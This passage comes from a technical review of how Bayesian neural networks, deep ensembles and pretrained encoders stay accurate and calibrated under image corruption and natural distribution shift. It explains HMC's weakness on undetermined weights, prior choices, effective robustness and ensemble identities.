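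On clean CIFAR-10 images, the small Bayesian network beats the ensemble. At severity level 4, the Bayesian network loses even to a single MAP network on most corruption types, including all four kinds of noise. The larger ResNet is most vulnerable to noise and blur.

Pixelation is an extreme case for the ResNet. Izmailov and colleagues first reported the problem in the companion paper, *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, where HMC and the single network are about equally accurate on average over all the corrupted images. The single network may also have been unusually accurate by chance. Wang and Aitchison trained five such networks with the same code and got a lower average accuracy than the published figure, which they suspect came from one random seed. The 25-point gap may therefore be an overestimate. The comparison with ensembles is more reliable, because an ensemble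 depends much less on any one training run, and HMC was less accurate than the ensemble at every corruption level from 1 to 5.

### Do the log-likelihoods agree?

For the small CIFAR-10 network, Izmailov and colleagues also report log-likelihoods and expected calibration errors (ECE), with three training runs for every method except the ensemble. At high severity, HMC is much worse than the ensemble on both measures, so the rankings by log-likelihood and accuracy match. The two rankings often differ when HMC is compared with the single MAP network. HMC has better log-likelihood and ECE on average, and is worse on both only for some corruption types, such as impulse noise and pixelation at level 5. For the ResNet, HMC's average log-likelihood at level 5 is slightly worse than the single network's.

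A method can make more errors and still have the better NLL if it makes them with less confidence. HMC's drop from clearly ahead to clearly behind is therefore mostly a finding about accuracy. On NLL, HMC clearly falls behind ensembles, but whether it falls behind a single network depends on the design and the corruption type.

Izmailov and colleagues argue that a good representation of uncertainty shouldn't amount to having "little idea" about an image that is only slightly unusual and still clearly recognisable. They therefore reject the defence that a Bayesian network is supposed to become unsure on strange images and that low accuracy there is no great fault. The proper scores support them, since the ensemble's probabilities show that more informative predictions were possible on the same images.

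### Weights that the training data leave undetermined

The corner pixels of MNIST images are always black. In a fully connected network, each first-layer neuron multiplies every pixel xᵢ by a weight wᵢ and sums the products. If xᵢ is zero in every training image, wᵢ has no effect on any training prediction, so the likelihood p(D|w) does not depend on wᵢ. Since the posterior is proportional to the likelihood times the prior, and the usual prior treats the weights as independent, the posterior for wᵢ is exactly its prior.

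The MAP network sets wᵢ to the value with the highest prior density, which is zero for a Gaussian centred on zero. In ordinary training, weight decay does this by shrinking any weight that doesn't help to fit the data. Each HMC sample contains a random value of wᵢ. The value of wᵢ doesn't affect the output until corruption makes the pixel nonzero. The MAP network then multiplies the pixel's new value by zero, while each sampled network multiplies it by a random number.

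Suppose 100 pixels are always black in training, the prior on each weight has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the test images contain Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 3. (Izmailov and colleagues used this prior width and noise level on MNIST.) Each product of a weight and its pixel's noise then has a standard deviation of 0.1 × 3 = 0.3, and the sum of all 100 has a standard deviation of 0.3 × √100 = 3. Every first-layer neuron in the sampled Bayesian network receives a random disturbance of this size, while those in the MAP network receive none from these pixels.

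In Bayesian linear regression, averaging over many samples cancels the disturbances. The random contributions average to zero, so the mean prediction stays the same and only the uncertainty grows, as it should. The effects don't cancel in a neural network because it is not linear in its weights. Izmailov and colleagues prove, under some technical conditions, that once such a pixel is bright enough, the class a sampled network predicts no longer depends on the rest of the image. Averaging many such networks gives a mixture of predictions unrelated to the picture. Its accuracy would be near chance but its probabilities fairly flat, which may be why HMC's NLL worsens less than its accuracy.

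One might also suspect the sampler, because HMC is exact only in the limit and a short run can miss whole regions of the posterior. More samples from the same run hardly help, since accuracy under the brightness corruption is 22.3% with 100 samples and 23.4% with 1,200. For the undetermined weights there is a stronger answer. If such a weight has a Gaussian prior with standard deviation α, the particle moves along it like a weight on a spring:

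w(t) = w₀ cos(t/α) + αr sin(t/α)

Here w₀ is the starting value and r is the random push, drawn from a standard normal distribution. Izmailov and colleagues stop the particle at t = πα/2, where the first term is zero and w = αr. This is a new draw from the prior, independent of the previous sample. HMC therefore samples these weights almost perfectly, so a better sampler would leave them just as random.

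### From black pixels to linear dependencies

Pixels that never change are a special case. Suppose two neighbouring pixels are always equal in training. Their contribution to a neuron is

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ = ½(w₁ + w₂)(x₁ + x₂) + ½(w₁ − w₂)(x₁ − x₂)

The second term is zero on every training image, so the data can determine the sum of the two weights but not their difference. The MAP network sets the difference to zero, while HMC draws it from the prior. When noise makes the two pixels unequal, the random weight difference in the HMC samples affects the output.

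The same holds for any linear combination of inputs that is constant over the training images. Many combinations are nearly constant across photographs, because neighbouring pixels tend to be alike. To find them, Izmailov and colleagues used principal components, which are directions in the space of images ordered by how much the training images vary along them. Along the directions with the least variation, the HMC weights followed the prior almost exactly and the MAP weights were close to zero. Noise along the 50 directions with the least variation badly damaged HMC's accuracy on MNIST but not the MAP network's. The two were similarly robust to noise along the 50 directions with the most variation.

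A convolutional layer applies the same small filter everywhere in the image, so a black corner no longer has its own weights. But the pixels within each patch the filter covers can also be linearly dependent. This explains much of why the effect of corruption depends on its type. Moving a digit leaves the patches almost unchanged, and convolutional Bayesian networks perform well on shifted digits. Gaussian noise adds variation in every direction, including those in which the weights are random.

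If the theory is right, HMC should also do worse than MAP on uncorrupted images when the training set is tiny, because 50 MNIST images can determine at most 50 of the 784 directions in the input. With 50 training images, HMC classified 53.4% of test digits correctly and the MAP network 66.4%, but with 1,000 images both reached about 90%. Ordinarily trained networks also became less robust to most corruptions when they started from large random weights and were trained without weight decay, which further supports the theory.

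Blur is harder to explain this way, because it smooths fine detail instead of adding variation where there was none. Pixelation also smooths detail within each block, although it adds sharp edges between blocks. Part of the damage may arise in later layers. A hidden neuron that is inactive on all training images is like a black pixel to the next layer, and corruption can activate it.

### Priors that fit the images

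Since the posterior copies the prior in the undetermined directions, a different prior can reduce the damage. Changing only its shape isn't enough: none of the heavier-tailed priors that Izmailov and colleagues tried matched the MAP network on all the MNIST corruptions. Their EmpCov prior takes the covariance matrix Σ of the training images and gives the first-layer weights the distribution

w ~ N(0, λΣ + εI)

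where λ sets the scale and ε is a small positive number. The prior variance along a principal component with variance σᵢ² is λσᵢ² + ε. Where the training images never vary, only ε is left, so the sampled weights stay close to zero. For convolutional layers, the covariance of image patches replaces Σ.

With this prior, HMC's accuracy for the convolutional network on MNIST rose from 32.7% to 58.3% under Gaussian noise and from 90.7% to 96.5% under impulse noise. On CIFAR-10, HMC with this prior was the only Bayesian variant that consistently matched the ensemble on log-likelihood and ECE. HMC was still less accurate than the MAP network under loss of contrast, and the prior helped little with brightness and fog on MNIST.

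Brightness and fog shift the average pixel value. Adding a constant c to every pixel adds c times the sum of a filter's weights to the filter's output, which can push the output below zero and switch the neuron off across the whole image. A second prior, SumFilter, therefore favours filters whose weights add up to nearly zero. It greatly improved accuracy under brightness and fog but not under Gaussian noise, so each prior helps with particular kinds of corruption.

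EmpCov can also be harmful because it allows large weights wherever the training images vary most. Izmailov and colleagues tested it on digits with ten extra pixels that revealed the class in training but not in testing. The fully connected network's NLL was 1.146 with EmpCov and 0.598 with the ordinary Gaussian prior.

Another option is to raise the posterior to a power of, say, 100. The resulting "cold" posterior is concentrated around the best-fitting weights. It helped against noise but improved results little on average, and it reduced accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images.

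### Why cruder approximations can escape

The members of a deep ensemble are approximate MAP networks, so each has small weights in the undetermined directions, and so does their average. Monte Carlo dropout also starts from a network trained in the ordinary way, and switching off some of its units doesn't fill the undetermined directions with random weights.

SVI with independent Gaussians avoids this problem for a different reason. In the example of the two equal pixels, suppose the data fix w₁ + w₂ to within about 0.01, while the prior gives each weight a standard deviation of 0.1. The true posterior is a narrow ridge along which the sum stays nearly fixed and the difference varies with a standard deviation of 0.14. Independent Gaussians can't represent this ridge, so to keep the sum accurate, SVI has to give each weight a standard deviation of about 0.01. The standard deviation of the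 difference is then only 0.014, so the poor approximation removes nine-tenths of the random variation that would do harm under noise.

This protection is incomplete because a weight attached to an always-black pixel can follow its prior without affecting any other weight, so SVI reproduces the fault there. This is consistent with the table, where SVI's result under Gaussian noise lies between those of HMC and the MAP network. A variational method with a full covariance matrix could represent the ridge and would reproduce the fault in full.

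SVI's good Brier scores on rotated and shifted digits in the benchmark by Ovadia and colleagues are therefore not evidence that a more accurate posterior would do even better. Those tests also used a convolutional network and the kinds of image change that harm HMC least.

### Later replies and newer samplers

Wang and Aitchison reused the ResNet's HMC samples and changed only how the network processes test images. Their method, ShiftMatch, rescales the signals from a batch of corrupted images at each layer so that their means and spatial covariances match those of the training images. If the training images did not vary in some direction, this rescaling shrinks the corrupted images' variation in that direction to almost nothing before it reaches the random weights. The table gives the percentage-point gain in CIFAR-10-C accuracy for HMC and for an ensemble of 50 networks.

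| Severity level | Gain, HMC | Gain, ensemble | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.2 | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| 2 | 8.9 | 3.7 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 12.8 | 6.2 | 6.6 |
| 4 | 18.3 | 9.1 | 9.2 |
| 5 | 24.6 | 12.4 | 12.2 |

After the correction, the two methods are about equally accurate, so the last column shows roughly how far HMC trailed the ensemble before the correction. This gap grows with each level of corruption. Correcting only the input images helped much less than correcting the later layers too, which supports the suspicion that some of the damage arises deeper in the network.

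ShiftMatch beats a plain ensemble, but it first uses a batch of corrupted test images, so it is an adaptation method. An ensemble with the same correction does as well as HMC. The plain ensemble also still has the best ECE. HMC's uncertainty is still useful for detecting images from a different dataset. HMC gave a randomly chosen house number lower confidence than a randomly chosen CIFAR-10 image 87% of the time, compared with 79% for the ensemble.

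Other remedies change the Bayesian model itself. *Tackling covariate shift with node-based Bayesian neural networks* (2022) puts the randomness on the network's units instead of its weights, so that training simulates a range of corruptions. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, Slavutsky and Blei (2025) let the prior depend on the new inputs as well as the training data, so that uncertainty rises for inputs far from the training data. They report substantially better uncertainty estimates under shift, using a variational approximation rather than HMC.

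Recent work on sampling mostly tries to reduce computation by estimating each step from a small batch of training images. In *Parameter Expanded Stochastic Gradient Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, Kim, Nam and colleagues (2025) write that such samplers usually perform worse than deep ensembles when training time is not a concern, because their samples are too alike. Their sampler represents each weight matrix as a product of several matrices, which makes the samples more varied, and they report better robustness than earlier samplers. They treat HMC as the ideal, which makes sense for judging how well a sampler explores the posterior, but matching HMC more closely could be a disadvantage under corruption.

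In *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2026), sampling outperforms approximate methods on CIFAR-10 with a small ResNet of 76,106 weights, and needs only 25% more computation than training an ensemble of ten. Each weight has a standard normal prior, ten times as wide as the one in the MNIST example. If the samples follow the posterior, the weights that the training data don't determine should vary even more than in that example, and sampling's lead on clean images may disappear when noise is added.

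## Whether results under corruption say more than results on clean images

A network that does better on clean images usually does better on corrupted ones too. The deep ensemble had the best Brier score at every quartile of the 2019 benchmark by Ovadia and colleagues, but that may be only because it is better on all images, clean or corrupted, in which case a test on clean images would have picked the same winner.

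Effective robustness separates these two possibilities. It is performance on shifted data beyond what performance on clean data predicts. Taori and colleagues introduced the idea for accuracy in 2020, and Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, extended it to the negative log-likelihood (NLL), the Brier score and calibration. One tests many ordinary single networks on both kinds of image and fits a trend β that predicts the shifted score from the clean one. For a score where lower is better, the effective robustness of a method f is

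β(clean score of f) − shifted score of f

Suppose an ordinary network's Brier score in fog is 0.10 plus twice its Brier score on clean images. Method A scores 0.08 on clean images and 0.26 in fog, as the trend predicts, so its effective robustness is zero. Method B scores 0.12 on clean images and 0.28 in fog. The trend predicts 0.34, so B's effective robustness is 0.06.

A still has the better score in fog. Effective robustness helps explain a result, but someone choosing a method for foggy images should look at the score itself.

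The relative corruption error of Hendrycks and Dietterich has a similar purpose, but it subtracts the clean error one for one, which works only if the trend has a slope of one. In the example the slope is two, so when an ordinary network improves on clean images, the gap between its fog error and its clean error also shrinks. Subtraction would therefore make the network look more robust than it is.

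### Why an ensemble beats its average member

Part of an ensemble's advantage is a mathematical certainty. Let p₁, …, p_M be the members' predictive distributions for one image, p̄ their average and δ the one-hot true label. Write ‖v‖² for the sum of the squared entries of v. Since pᵢ − δ = (pᵢ − p̄) + (p̄ − δ), squaring and averaging over the members gives

(1/M) Σᵢ ‖pᵢ − δ‖² = ‖p̄ − δ‖² + (1/M) Σᵢ ‖pᵢ − p̄‖²

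The cross term vanishes because the differences pᵢ − p̄ add up to zero. The left side is the members' average Brier score, and the first term on the right is the ensemble's. The ensemble's score is therefore better than the members' average by exactly the variance among their predictions.

Equation 6 in the paper by Abe and colleagues has the wrong sign. It sets the ensemble's score minus the average score equal to the variance, which would make every ensemble worse than its members. The inequality just before it and the last line of the appendix derivation have the right sign.

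For the NLL, the argument uses Jensen's inequality. The function −ln x is convex, so the logarithmic penalty of an average probability is never more than the average of the penalties:

−ln p̄(y) ≤ (1/M) Σᵢ [−ln pᵢ(y)]

Three of the five networks from the first section give cat a probability of 0.90 and dog 0.05, and the other two give dog 0.90 and cat 0.05. Each network spreads the remaining 0.05 evenly over the other eight classes.

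| True class and score | Average member | Ensemble | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, Brier score | 0.693 | 0.346 | 0.347 |
| Dog, Brier score | 1.033 | 0.686 | 0.347 |
| Cat, NLL | 1.262 | 0.580 | 0.682 |
| Dog, NLL | 1.840 | 0.942 | 0.898 |

The Brier gain is the same whichever animal the image shows, because the variance doesn't depend on the label, so the gain can be measured on unlabelled images. The NLL gain does depend on the label.

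Both results hold for every image at every severity level, so beating its average member under heavy noise is not evidence that an ensemble is especially robust. Only the size of the gain is informative. The best member can still beat the ensemble, since the comparison is with the average member. An ensemble's accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) are not guaranteed to be at least as good as its average member's.

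### Do the members disagree more on shifted images?

If the members' disagreement grew especially fast on unfamiliar images, an ensemble would have something that a single network lacks. Abe and colleagues tested this with a second identity. Define the uncertainty of a predictive distribution as U(p) = 1 − Σₖ pₖ². Then

U(p̄) = variance among members + average U of the members

In the example, each member has an uncertainty of 0.187 and the ensemble has 0.534. The difference is again the variance, 0.347.

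They trained ten ensembles of five networks on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet. As earlier work had found, the members disagreed more on shifted images. But between clean and shifted images on which the members were, on average, equally uncertain, the difference was usually a few per cent or statistically insignificant. So the members disagree more on shifted images mainly because more of those images leave each member uncertain on its own. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found much the same for images of unknown classes.

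Abe and colleagues found the pattern less consistent under synthetic corruption, which they tested with CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C. For one architecture, DenseNet-169, disagreement rose considerably under Gaussian noise at level 5, even among equally uncertain images. They give priority to the natural shifts, but these exceptions matter for a study of severity because an ensemble has most to gain under heavy noise.

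They also compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one wider network, WideResNet-18-4. Both had a Brier score of about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set collected by the same procedure. For each image, they calculated how much the ensemble and the wider network each improved on a single ResNet-18. These improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1.

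Some of this correlation arises because both improvements are calculated by subtracting the same ResNet-18's score, so both alternatives can improve a lot on an image where the ResNet-18 did terribly. The control comparisons are therefore more convincing, and in them the ensemble and the wide network resembled each other about as much as two equally good ensembles or two equally good single networks did.

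### One trend for single networks and ensembles

Abe and colleagues ran their main test of effective robustness on 137 CIFAR-10 networks and 78 ImageNet networks that other researchers had trained, plus networks of their own. The shifted images came from CINIC-10, which has the CIFAR-10 classes but takes its pictures from ImageNet, and ImageNetV2, a newer test set that follows ImageNet's original collection procedure. The table gives R², the share of the variation in shifted scores that a linear fit on the clean scores explains, with single networks and ensembles fitted together.

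| Measure | CIFAR-10 to CINIC-10 | ImageNet to ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 0.853 | 0.995 |
| NLL | 0.894 | 0.989 |
| Brier score | 0.876 | 0.989 |
| Root squared calibration error | 0.791 | 0.111 |

Ensembles followed the same trend as single networks on all four measures, so they had no effective robustness. Mixing several network designs in one ensemble didn't change this. The few networks with Monte Carlo dropout also followed the trend.

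The fits have some weaknesses. The CINIC-10 fit includes only 54 single networks, and many of its 380 ensembles share members. The paper reports nearly equal coefficients for separate lines through the single networks and the ensembles, but these are probably intercepts, not slopes. With 367 models and an R² of 0.995, the slope would have a t-statistic of about 270, but the table gives 90. The main evidence that the two slopes agree is therefore the overlap of the plotted points.

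Clean ECE hardly predicts shifted ECE. The root squared calibration error replaces the absolute gaps in the ECE with squared ones and takes the square root of their weighted average:

√( Σₛ (nₛ / N) (accₛ − confₛ)² )

This version did better on CINIC-10 but failed on ImageNetV2 (last row of the table), where the networks split into two groups by design, one with low shifted error and one with high. Only one of these two pairs of datasets therefore supports the claim that squared calibration error carries over from clean to shifted images.

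Calibration probably transfers worse than accuracy from clean to corrupted images, because temperature scaling can change calibration without changing which classes the network predicts. Two networks can therefore have the same ECE on clean images while one is much more overconfident than the other on corrupted images.

Ensembles showed some effective robustness in one case, when measured by ECE on CIFAR-10.1. For the other two pairs of datasets, their ECEs overlapped with those of single networks.

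The appendix repeats the analysis on ImageNet-C for brightness, contrast, fog and Gaussian noise at levels 1, 3 and 5. Under strong corruption, the single networks no longer follow a clear line, but the ensembles still overlap heavily with them and do not rise above the trend. The appendix omits 11 of the 15 ImageNet-C corruption types, and for CIFAR-10-C it covers only disagreement among ensemble members, so the evidence on graded corruption is more limited than the evidence on natural shifts.

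### Wider networks and ranking reversals

Abe and colleagues found that a larger network can replace an ensemble, because single networks that matched an ensemble on clean images usually matched it on shifted ones too. This doesn't contradict the 2019 control experiment, in which wider networks did no better under corruption, since that experiment tested only whether extra width would reproduce the ensemble's results. Abe and colleagues acknowledge that a single network that matches an ensemble isn't always easy to train, and they still recommend ensembling as a dependable way to improve a model, though it takes a lot of computation.

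If the score on corrupted images were a strictly increasing function of the score on clean images, any two methods would rank in the same order on both. Every genuine ranking reversal therefore departs from that trend. For example, networks sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo lead on clean images but fall behind under noise, and their effective robustness for accuracy is strongly negative.

One reason such reversals can coexist with an R² of 0.99 is the choice of models. Most models in the study are ordinary networks that differ in design and size. Methods that show reversals, such as Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and possibly stochastic variational inference, change how the weights are found, so they can respond differently to unfamiliar images.

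The other is that the ImageNet models vary widely in quality, from AlexNet to much stronger networks. A line through such different models can fit well without correctly ordering those that perform similarly. The residuals have a standard deviation of √(1 − R²) times the total, which is 10% for the Brier score on ImageNetV2 and 35% on CINIC-10. Several methods in the 2019 benchmark had nearly equal scores, so a general trend is little help in predicting their order.

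So the ensemble's lead under corruption may well come mostly from its lead on clean images, while the behaviour of the Bayesian methods had to be discovered by testing them on corrupted images. To find out which applies to a new method, an experimenter can train ordinary networks of several sizes, fit a trend between their clean and corrupted scores for each corruption type and level, and compare the new method with it. The NLL and the Brier score each need their own trend.

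### When calibration survives a shift

A clean test predicts calibration poorly. Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, derive a condition that helps explain when a synthetic corruption test could fail to predict calibration any better for natural shifts. The condition applies to covariate shift, in which each image keeps its class probabilities.

Among images with the same predictive distribution p, the observed frequency of class k is the average of those images' true probabilities:

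P(y = k | p) = E[ P(y = k | x) | p ]

These frequencies stay the same after a shift if and only if the average on the right stays the same for every p. This can happen even when the images change a great deal. In one of the paper's examples, the centre of the input distribution moves from −0.5 to 0.5, but the calibration error doesn't change because the confidence and the true probability are both symmetric around zero.

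Suppose a network has a confidence of 0.8 on a group of images, and its chance of being right is 0.9 for half of them and 0.7 for the rest, so it is calibrated for the group. If a shift raises the share of harder images to 80%, accuracy falls to 0.74 and the network becomes overconfident, even though its chance of being right on each image is unchanged. The shift causes miscalibration because these chances vary within the group, which is the grouping loss described earlier.

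Adding noise to images and taking them from a new hospital can change this mixture in different ways, even if both reduce accuracy by the same amount. A method that corrects the network's confidence in one case may not help in the other.

### Methods that win on corruption benchmarks

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification*, report a clear case in which results on corrupted images did not transfer to natural shifts. They compared ordinary training with AugMix, which trains a network on mixtures of randomly altered copies of each image. They tested both on the corrupted images of CIFAR-10-C and on three natural shifts: tissue slides from another hospital (Camelyon17), pictures from new wildlife cameras (iWildCam) and satellite images from other regions (FMoW). All values are percentages.

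| Test images | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, AugMix | ECE, ordinary | ECE, AugMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 74.1 | 82.5 | 23.5 | 11.0 |
| Camelyon17 | 86.8 | 71.0 | 12.2 | 17.0 |
| iWildCam | 77.5 | 49.1 | 15.0 | 22.2 |
| FMoW | 52.3 | 27.5 | 41.9 | 48.7 |

AugMix halves the ECE on CIFAR-10-C but raises it on all three natural shifts. After temperature scaling, its ECE is worse than that of ordinary training only on Camelyon17, but this matters little when its accuracy on FMoW is about half as high. Accuracy losses this large suggest that the alterations, or their settings, suited these images badly. The result shows that success on CIFAR-10-C doesn't always carry over to natural shifts.

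Choosing by ECE can also favor the wrong method on a natural shift. Zhang and colleagues propose training partly on images filtered to remove fine detail, and correcting any update that would worsen calibration on the unfiltered images. On Camelyon17, this gave an ECE of 1.14% and an NLL of 0.309. PCGrad, a different rule for combining the two goals, had a worse ECE of 3.38% but a better NLL of 0.291 and higher accuracy.

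Roschewitz and colleagues studied natural shifts on a larger scale, with 420 models and eight tasks on images ranging from mammograms to animal photographs. Their results can help check whether methods that did well on synthetic corruption also do well on natural shifts, but can't be used to find the severity at which a ranking changes, because these shifts have no severity levels.

One such method is energy-based scaling, which gives each image its own temperature and performed very well on CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C. It uses a small set of unrelated images, here photographs of textures, to fit its settings. Roschewitz and colleagues tried the same with ordinary temperature scaling. They added texture images equal to about 10% of the clean validation set, labelled each with equal probabilities for all classes, and fitted one temperature to everything. This did at least as well as energy-based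 scaling under natural shift, so the extra images seem to matter more than the more complex formula. A second method designed for shifted data, density-aware calibration, helped greatly on mammograms, made some results worse on tissue slides and had little effect on several other tasks.

Half of the eight tasks also involve a change in how common the classes are, which corruption benchmarks never test. This change directly affects the Brier score. With two classes, a forecast that always gives the class frequencies as its probabilities scores 0.50 if the classes are equally common and 0.18 if one makes up 90% of the images. So a network's raw Brier score could improve at a hospital where the disease is rarer, even if its forecasts were no better. Comparisons between methods on the same shifted images are still fair.

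### Pretraining, ensembling and the cost on clean images

A foundation model is a large network trained on a broad collection of images that can be adapted to particular tasks. Roschewitz and colleagues fine-tuned several, including CLIP and DINOv2, and compared them with networks trained from scratch. The fine-tuned models were better calibrated on both clean and shifted images, whichever calibration method was used. Their advantage was especially large in the Brier score, which also reflects their higher accuracy. After a further experiment on model size, the researchers attributed the improvement in calibration to pretraining rather than to the number of weights.

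That is an improvement everywhere, so it doesn't show that pretraining brings effective robustness. The distinction matters because networks that perform almost equally well on clean images can differ under corruption. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned small pretrained transformers on CIFAR-10. With ordinary training, Swin-Tiny and DeiT-Small have nearly the same clean accuracy (97.87% and 97.88%), but their accuracies averaged over all levels of CIFAR-10-C are 84.6% and 89.1%. Their ECE ranking reverses, since Swin-Tiny is slightly better calibrated on clean images (0.97% against 1.12%) but worse under corruption (8.4% against 5.8%).

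In the study by Roschewitz and colleagues, ensembles of three models also improved both ECE and Brier score compared with the average of their own members. The Brier improvement was bound to occur for ensembles that simply average their members' probabilities, although Roschewitz and colleagues describe it as the more striking of the two. The ECE improvement is more informative because ECE could have worsened. Ensembles of fine-tuned foundation models had the best calibration overall.

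Methods that improved calibration under shift often worsened it on clean images. Fitting the temperature with texture images did this on several tasks, and so did training with both label smoothing, which replaces the one-hot label with a slightly flatter one, and entropy regularisation, which rewards less confident predictions. Without later calibration, combining these two penalties on overconfidence gave networks trained from scratch the lowest shifted ECE on seven of the eight tasks and the lowest shifted Brier score on six. After recalibration, no training method was consistently better than ordinary training.

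Ensembles were better calibrated under shift when temperature scaling was applied to each member before averaging, but better calibrated on clean images when it was applied to the average. Averaging calibrated members tends to produce cautious predictions. A temperature fitted afterwards on clean images probably removes this caution, which would have helped under shift. Texture images often made ensembles worse, perhaps because they added caution to predictions that were already cautious.

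A user who expects mostly clean images may reasonably prefer a method that scores better on them, even if it scores worse on corrupted images. Readers need both scores to see this trade-off.

### Satellite images under growing cloud cover

Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested pretrained models at each level of corruption. They took 16 encoders, which turn an image into a list of features. Eight were pretrained on satellite or aerial images, seven were pretrained on ordinary photographs, and one used random filters. They trained only a linear classifier on top of each encoder, using clean satellite or aerial images. The test images had simulated cloud and shadow, sensor noise or motion blur at five levels, with cloud growing from about 20% of the image to full coverage. The table gives the ECE under cloud, averaged over four datasets. ConvNeXt-L is a large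 modern network pretrained on photographs.

| Encoder | Clean | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite pretraining, mean | 0.034 | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Photograph pretraining, mean | 0.038 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.048 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| Swin-Tiny | 0.064 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.32 |
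| Random filters | 0.039 | 0.27 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.82 |

Calibration on clean images hardly predicts calibration under cloud. Random filters look as well calibrated as the pretrained encoders on clean images but are by far the worst calibrated under cloud. Swin-Tiny has the highest clean ECE of all 16 encoders and the lowest at level 3. Large-scale pretraining doesn't prevent the decline in calibration, since ConvNeXt-L ends up worse calibrated than its group's average.

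The encoders pretrained on satellite images had the higher mean ECE for every type and level of corruption, although the two groups were equally good on clean images. Lehmann and colleagues found that the features of these encoders tended to change less under corruption, which may keep the classifier's confidence high as it makes more errors. They present this explanation as a hypothesis because the groups also differ in network design and training methods.

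At cloud level 3, temperature scaling fitted on 400 clean images per dataset barely changes the mean ECE, which goes from 0.400 to 0.403 for the satellite-pretrained encoders and from 0.241 to 0.251 for the photograph-pretrained ones. These averages combine increases and decreases. Among the eight satellite-pretrained encoders, ECE and NLL both rise for five and both fall for three. Their mean NLL still falls by 0.35, because Prithvi's falls by 3.28. The mean NLL of the other seven rises slightly.

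This probably happened because some classifiers were underconfident on clean images, so the fitted temperature made them more confident. Swin-Tiny seems to be one of them. Its underconfidence appeared to be a fault on clean images but helped under cloud, and temperature scaling raised its ECE at level 3 by 0.069.

The study also tested ensembles of five linear classifiers on the same frozen encoder. For Prithvi, the ensemble's Brier score was worse than the single classifier's by 0.050 at level 1 and 0.066 at level 5. This doesn't contradict the identity for ensembles, because the single classifier was trained with a different algorithm and wasn't a member of the ensemble. Classifiers that differ only in a linear last layer are also likely to be almost alike, so there is little variance for an ensemble to gain from. We can therefore conclude little from these results about ensembles of whole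 networks.

Replacing the linear classifier with a Gaussian process roughly halved the ECE under heavy cloud, but tripled it on clean images, from 0.036 to 0.108. Roschewitz and colleagues found the same trade-off under natural shift.

Lehmann and colleagues compared rankings across cloud levels using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap. The 16 encoders form 120 pairs. Between clean images and cloud level 3, τ was 0.39 for accuracy, so about 83 pairs kept their order. For ECE it was 0.07, or about 64 pairs, and chance alone would give 60. Rankings by ECE at levels 3 and 5 agreed much better, with a τ of 0.72, so a test under moderate cloud was a far better guide to the ranking under heavy cloud than a clean test was.

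Part of the instability may come from the clean ranking itself. The encoders' clean ECEs all lie between 0.020 and 0.064, and three of the four test sets have only about 1,000 images, so chance could easily reorder many of the encoders. Accuracy rankings under sensor noise also bore almost no relation to the clean ones, with a τ of 0.05 at level 3, but mean accuracy there was only 15%. The rank correlations cover only accuracy and ECE, not the NLL or the Brier score, so it is unknown whether a ranking by a proper score would have changed less under clouds.
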